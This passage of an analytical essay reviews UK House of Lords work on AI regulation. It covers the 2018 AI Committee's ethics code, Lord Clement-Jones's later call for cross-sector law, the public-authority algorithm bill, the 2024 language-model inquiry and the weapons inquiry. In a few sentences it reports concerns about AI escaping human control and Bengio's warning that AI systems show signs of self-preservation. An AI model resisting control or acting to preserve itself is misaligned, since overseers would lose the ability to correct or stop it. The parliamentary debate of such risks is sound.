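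The committee asked Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia how the company made sure that staff knew and followed its ethical principles. He struggled to answer, saying that "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The committee concluded that such principles could become "a meaningless box-ticking exercise" without some way of putting them into practice. It also called AdChoices, the advertising industry's voluntary scheme for telling people about targeted adverts, "largely ineffective", yet it still wanted industry to take the lead in telling consumers when AI makes important decisions about them.

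Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, was more optimistic and expected companies with ethics boards and clear policies to attract more customers. That may be true when the customer is also the person at risk, but the customer is often someone else. In the warehouse case, the customer is the employer, and the packer has no choice of supplier.

The committee's plan for outside checks and a seal of approval made its code stronger than a company's private list of principles. But a company that did not want supervision could decline to sign, and one that broke the code would lose only the seal.

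The Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made a more general criticism in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He observed that many AI codes resemble the principles of medical ethics, but that AI development lacks four things medicine has: a common aim and a duty to patients, a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold doctors to account. The AI Committee's proposal would have added a little of that accountability. But its principle that AI should serve "the common good" needed a great deal of interpretation before anyone could check whether a company was following it.

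Defenders of the committee can fairly reply that it saw the code as a possible basis for later law, not a permanent substitute. This also partly answers Lynch. If there is no precedent for what is acceptable, a few years of supervised practice might create some, and Parliament could then legislate with better information.

Ministers followed the committee's advice not to legislate, but the plan also depended on someone writing a code to fill the gap and someone deciding when to replace it with law, and neither happened. The committee was not responsible for that failure, though it had reason to expect one. It had noted the slow progress of the government's ethical framework for data science, announced in 2016, and said there were "reasons to be sceptical" about the next initiative.

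### "Far more mundane" risks

The AI Committee set superintelligence aside to concentrate on narrow AI. It relied on the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge for its view that general AI had made little or no progress. Other witnesses complained that talk of superintelligence distracted from more immediate problems.

The Lords committee was right that the immediate problems were serious. Its 2018 report opens with an imagined day in the near future when an MP says that a damaging video of her is a fake and a spammer imitates the writing style of the reader's partner. By 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights was hearing about sexual deepfakes of women and girls, biased profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. Witnesses also told the Joint Committee that the government's approach would not cope with harms that spread so easily, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’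 AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

The committee's view of general AI is out of date. It described narrow systems as "limited in the range of tasks they can perform", which is no longer true of the leading models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights described models that competently perform a wide range of tasks, and groups of AI agents that work together with some autonomy. In the June debate, Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, said that the AI company Anthropic had kept its model Claude Mythos from the public because of its dangerous capabilities. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, reported that Anthropic put the chance that AI would be able to improve itself by 2028 at more than 50% (Hansard).

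Parliamentarians now treat the risks of advanced AI as a subject for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended banning the development of very powerful AI, including superintelligence, that risks causing widespread and very serious harm, for example by escaping human control. The astronomer Lord Rees was more concerned about a serious risk that does not require superintelligence: a breakdown or sabotage of electricity grids and other networks that could spread around the world.

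The change matters because sector-led regulation suits narrow AI. A program that only reads X-rays clearly falls under the medicines regulator, but a model that gives medical advice, writes software and finds security flaws spans several sectors, and some of its dangers exist before anyone puts it to a particular use. The Bishop of Hereford therefore told the Lords that regulating AI sector by sector was insufficient, and asked for controls "at the point of development".

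Baroness Lloyd replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. For the most capable models, she pointed to the government's AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 of them and persuaded developers to strengthen their safeguards. Lord Harper and Lord Markham also praised the institute, but it has no statutory powers, and developers work with it voluntarily. Lord Young took Anthropic's decision to submit Mythos for testing as a sign that companies have a commercial incentive to be safe. Lord Watson feared that the next developer might be less careful, and Anthropic's decision is weak evidence of how other companies will behave.

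So even the defenders of sector regulators rely on a body that isn't tied to any one sector. Lord Tarassenko wanted to establish it in law as an independent institute, partly because a future government could otherwise close it overnight.

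## Lord Clement-Jones's later work and later Lords inquiries

Lord Clement-Jones no longer agrees with his committee's 2018 advice, in paragraph 386, that a general AI law would be inappropriate "at this stage". By 2024 he had concluded that relying on separate regulators left too many gaps, and by 2026 he also feared that people might lose control of AI altogether. On 4 June 2026 he asked ministers why they would not bring forward a "cross-sector framework" that, he said, the House, the public and the experts all wanted (Hansard, 2026).

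### How the chairman changed his mind

One of his early proposals for an AI law was a private member's bill, introduced in the 2021–22 session and described in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL] 2021-22*. It would have made public bodies assess their automated decision-making systems and created a minister for standards in algorithm use, but it did not become law. The bill covered only the public sector, so he could propose it without abandoning the 2018 advice against a law for the whole economy.

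On 25 May 2022 he opened the Lords debate on the 2020 follow-up. He recalled the AI Committee's view that blanket regulation would be inappropriate, but said that "some horizontality across government, business and society" (rules that apply in every sector) was now needed, particularly for accountability and transparency. According to Hansard (2022), he wanted regulation to include standards for risk assessment, audit and monitoring. He also pointed out that the EU's planned AI Act would apply outside the EU, so Britain would need to conform to some extent anyway. Ministers had not yet decided between horizontal and sector-led rules, and he was pushing them towards horizontal rules, though he did not ask for an AI bill.

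He went further on 22 March 2024, when he supported a bill by Lord Holmes of Richmond that would have created a central AI authority. In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, he describes the 2023 white paper as "a minimalist approach". He complained that it gave regulators principles to apply but no new powers, named no lead regulator and did not address the gaps between regulators, such as the workplace, which had no effective regulator. He preferred to combine risk-based rules across sectors with specific rules for sectors such as finance, and to bind both AI developers and the organisations that use AI.

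None of those objections depends on AI having become more powerful. In 2018 the AI Committee told the government to look for gaps in regulation, and six years later its chairman thought ministers still did not appreciate that gaps existed. He had reasonable grounds for changing his mind, since the case for relying on existing regulators had depended on someone looking for them.

The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. A year later, Lord Clement-Jones asked why it was not acting more urgently. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that there would be a consultation and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones was still waiting on 8 January 2026, when he told ministers that voluntary approaches were failing. He asked whether regulating AI only where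 people use it gave a "free pass" to the developers of general models, as recorded in Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026). Lord Leong replied for the government that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that ministers were still working out which level to regulate.

Three weeks later, on 29 January, he made a different argument. The Lords were debating an international moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every domain. He said the government's focus on regulating use "fails fundamentally" in that case, because by then people would have lost the ability to control the system at all. A sector regulator cannot supervise the use of "something more intelligent than the regulator". Any effective rule must therefore apply during development. Parallel Parliament reproduces his account of what had changed:

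- Leading companies had made superintelligence their explicit goal, and many experts thought it could arrive within five to ten years.
- The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had warned that AI systems showed signs of self-preservation.
- In September 2025 Anthropic had detected a large cyber espionage campaign that used AI agents.
- Nobody had a method for containing or controlling a system more intelligent than people.

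Lord Clement-Jones joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In 2018, his committee had set the subject aside because it considered superintelligence a remote prospect.

The espionage campaign is weaker evidence for his argument than the other items, since it shows people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. The argument also applies only to extremely capable systems, so it does not show that a financial regulator is the wrong body to check a program that assesses mortgages. For ordinary uses of AI, his case for a cross-sector law still depends on the gaps he described in 2024.

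The AI Committee had wanted a summit to agree a common ethical framework, and at a conference in May 2025 Lord Clement-Jones was still calling for faster progress on international standards, which he thought would make the differences between countries' rules less important. He cited an existing standard for managing AI. *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation* (Hogg, 2025) reports that another panellist, the head of an AI governance company, doubted that such a general standard could show what was happening inside a particular company's systems.

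Lord Clement-Jones regularly declares in these debates that he is a consultant to the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy and regulation. Although new rules can bring a law firm work, the connection does not explain why his view changed, because he was already a partner there when his committee advised against a general law. He has also co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI for nine years, which let him continue with the subject after the AI Committee dissolved. All-party groups are informal, however, and ministers have not undertaken to answer their reports as they do for select committees.

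### His bill on automated decisions by public bodies

His most detailed proposal is the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill, which he introduced on 9 September 2024. That spring, he had proposed a similar idea in amendments to the previous government's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (UK Parliament). One amendment would have required public authorities to minimise harm from their automated systems. The legal charities JUSTICE and Public Law Project (2024) supported his amendments in a briefing for peers. The bill and his amendments fell because of the general election.

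The 2024 bill would have applied in England and Wales to the public authorities listed in the Equality Act, which include government departments, councils, NHS bodies and police forces. It covered any system that they developed or bought from six months after the bill became law, if the system helped to "inform, recommend or make" an administrative decision about someone using their services. It exempted national security systems and programs that merely do sums an official could otherwise do by hand. The main duties, as set out in UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, were these:

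| Clause | Duty |
|---|---|
| 3 | Assess the system's risks and benefits before deployment, with outside scrutiny and a check for bias, and publish the result within 30 days |
| 4 | Publish a record of how the system works, why the authority wants it and how people oversee it |
| 5 | Announce its use on a public register, give affected people a personal explanation, monitor the results and carry out regular audits |
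| 6 | Train staff, and make sure that whoever takes the final decision has the authority and competence to challenge the system |
| 7 | Keep logs for five years, normally, including whether officials followed the system's recommendation |
| 8 | Do not use a system if contracts, technical barriers or intellectual property prevent proper scrutiny |
| 9 | Ministers must ensure that people can challenge decisions and obtain redress through an independent dispute service |

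The remaining clauses dealt with the bill's purpose, regulations, definitions and start date.

Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, councils' algorithms had secretly scored some 540,000 benefits applicants. Under his bill, a council that bought software to give every housing benefit applicant a fraud score would have had to check it for bias and publish the assessment before using it. An applicant whose claim the software delayed could have found it on the register, received an explanation and taken the case to the dispute service. The log would have shown whether the official simply followed the score.

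The strongest safeguards in data protection law apply only to solely automated decisions, whereas the bill also covered systems that advise an official. It would not have helped the warehouse packer in the earlier example, whose employer is a private company. The Labour peer Lord Knight asked why the bill covered only public authorities, and mentioned logistics workers managed by software. Lord Clement-Jones replied that if ministers had reservations about his "limited Bill", they would have even more about a broader one.

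Clauses 5 and 8 of the bill would have turned much of the AI Committee's 2018 demand for explainable decisions into law for public bodies. But the principles for staff in the bill's first schedule follow the OECD's principles rather than the five the committee had written for its own AI code.

At the second reading on 13 December 2024, the Conservative spokesman Viscount Camrose supported the bill's aims but called it too prescriptive. He thought the word "algorithmic" could cover almost any process, and that reassessing a system after every update was impractical because systems often change daily. The second objection overstates the duty, since clause 3 required a new assessment only when a system's functionality or scope changed. Baroness Lane-Fox, a crossbench peer who chaired the design panel for the government's new digital centre, was more sympathetic but warned that similar rules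 in Canada had been slow and expensive to implement. Lord Clement-Jones had based his bill on the Canadian directive and thought it "perfectly practical". The debates are in Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024).

Baroness Jones, for the government, expressed "reservations" about the bill. Departments already had to publish records of their algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. She preferred to enforce the standard as government policy because ministers could adjust it more easily than a statute. Lord Clement-Jones counted six records at the standard's launch in 2022 and only three since. Departments added 14 in December 2024 and 10 more by early February. His criticism may have embarrassed them into publishing faster, but Baroness Jones said at the second reading that a number of records were already complete,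 so the timing does not show that his bill was the cause.

The bill passed the Lords on 7 February 2025 without amendment. It received only a first reading in the Commons, a formality without debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024). It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026, because private members' bills do not carry over to the next session.

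He had also tabled amendments on automated decisions to the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill, which became law in 2025. By February of that year ministers had made a concession, promising that the Information Commissioner's Office would write a code of conduct on such decisions for the public and private sectors, which he welcomed. But the Act does not include the compulsory algorithmic impact assessments or public register he wanted.

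### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes, a Conservative, has gone further towards a general law than his former chairman, Lord Clement-Jones. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in 2023, would have put common principles into law, required companies to appoint "AI responsible officers", and imposed duties to label AI-generated material and disclose the data and copyrighted works used in training. It would also have created a central authority with a duty to look for gaps in regulation. The AI Committee had given the same task to the Office for AI, which had no statutory duty to do it.

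The bill expired before the 2024 election. Lord Holmes introduced a second version on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage, so it lapsed too. He relaunched the campaign in February 2026 at an event where Lord Clement-Jones also spoke. His paper for the event, Holmes (2026), argues that having many regulators without AI expertise amounts in practice to having "no competent regulator at all". It also notes that ministers had indicated that legislation was needed on the most capable models, copyright and chatbots, while resisting a general bill.

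His work and Lord Clement-Jones's show that two prominent members of the AI Committee now want binding law, but not that the other 11 members do.

### The 2024 inquiry into language models

The Communications and Digital Committee, a permanent Lords committee chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, examined the technology behind chatbots in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. Neither Lord Clement-Jones nor Lord Holmes was a member at the time, although Lord Holmes had joined by June 2026. The report's subject overlapped only partly with that of the AI Committee, which had mostly considered systems built for one task.

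Lord Clement-Jones's committee and Baroness Stowell's later committee gave similar advice about legislation. Baroness Stowell's committee thought extensive new law aimed at language models was premature, because the technology was too new and uncertain and the risk of stifling innovation too great. Seven weeks later, Lord Clement-Jones spoke in favour of a cross-sector bill, moving away from his own committee's position.

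Baroness Stowell's 2024 committee went further than the AI Committee, whose formal recommendation on regulators had been about their resources. It wanted the main regulators to have standard powers in the meantime to obtain information and examine AI systems, backed by meaningful penalties. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and criticised the slow progress of the central team that was supposed to support regulators.

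The committee thought the most immediate danger was that language models would make existing crimes easier and cheaper, including cyberattacks, terrorism, the production of child abuse images and disinformation. It considered a catastrophe with thousands of British deaths unlikely within three years but could not rule one out, and it thought a threat to human existence highly unlikely within a decade. It also thought ministers had concentrated too much on extreme risks. This is close to the AI Committee's preference for "more mundane" problems, but the 2024 committee put dates on its forecasts and admitted that the lack of agreed warning signs was a serious gap. Lord Clement-Jones was considerably more alarmed in his January 2026 speech, in which he described superintelligence as possible in five to ten years.

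Market power worried both committees. In 2018 the AI Committee urged the government and the competition authority to review how large technology companies might monopolise data. By 2024 the concern also covered AI models. Baroness Stowell's committee wanted competition to be an explicit aim of AI policy, and warned that large developers might persuade officials to write rules that suited them and kept out smaller rivals.

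Copyright was not among the AI Committee's main recommendations, but one of the 2024 committee's strongest complaints was that some companies were training models on copyrighted work without permission or payment. The 2024 committee told ministers to say whether existing law protected creators sufficiently and, if not, to update it rather than wait years for the courts.

The government replied that spring, agreeing with much of the general direction and pointing to work under way on safety and on regulators' skills. It would not take a position on the disputed copyright question while it was before the courts, and Baroness Stowell publicly criticised that part of the reply as inadequate. The argument continued under the next government. In June 2026 Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that publishers and other content providers had already made 274 licensing agreements with AI developers, which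 he took as proof that licensing was possible. He complained that ministers had sidelined even a requirement for web crawlers to identify themselves (Hansard).

### The weapons inquiry

The AI Committee had a more direct successor on weapons. The committee had criticised the British definition of an autonomous weapon, which ministers at first refused to change. In May 2022, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, reminded the Lords that the committee had thought the subject deserved "an inquiry of its own", and said one might happen soon (Hansard).

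The House appointed the AI in Weapon Systems Committee in January 2023, chaired by the crossbench peer Lord Lisvane. Lord Browne and Lord Clement-Jones were members. The appointment is better evidence of the AI Committee's influence than most of its recommendations to ministers, because the House chooses its own inquiries and supporters of an inquiry were there to press for one. But the war in Ukraine and the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy of June 2022 were also good reasons to investigate, and they were much more recent than the AI Committee's work.

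The new committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. Its main recommendations were that the government should:

- lead international efforts to regulate autonomous weapons
- adopt a working definition of them
- ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use
- prohibit the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications
- give Parliament enough information to scrutinise the policy, and improve how the ministry buys and tests AI.

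The 2023 committee's conclusion on the definition of autonomous weapons continued the AI Committee's from 2018. It proposed to call a weapon fully autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction by an operator. This is very close to the American definition that the AI Committee had contrasted with Britain's. The 2023 committee added a category of partially autonomous weapons, for systems that make some of these decisions themselves. Its recommendations on human control and nuclear weapons went well beyond anything the AI Committee had recommended.

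Ministers replied in early 2024 and again declined to adopt an official definition, arguing that a narrow one could soon be out of date. They restated their commitment to human political control of nuclear weapons, a weaker promise than a ban on AI throughout the nuclear command system. In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the government remained committed to "context-appropriate human involvement" in the use of force. That phrase lets ministers decide how much involvement each weapon requires, whereas the 2023 committee had wanted human control throughout.
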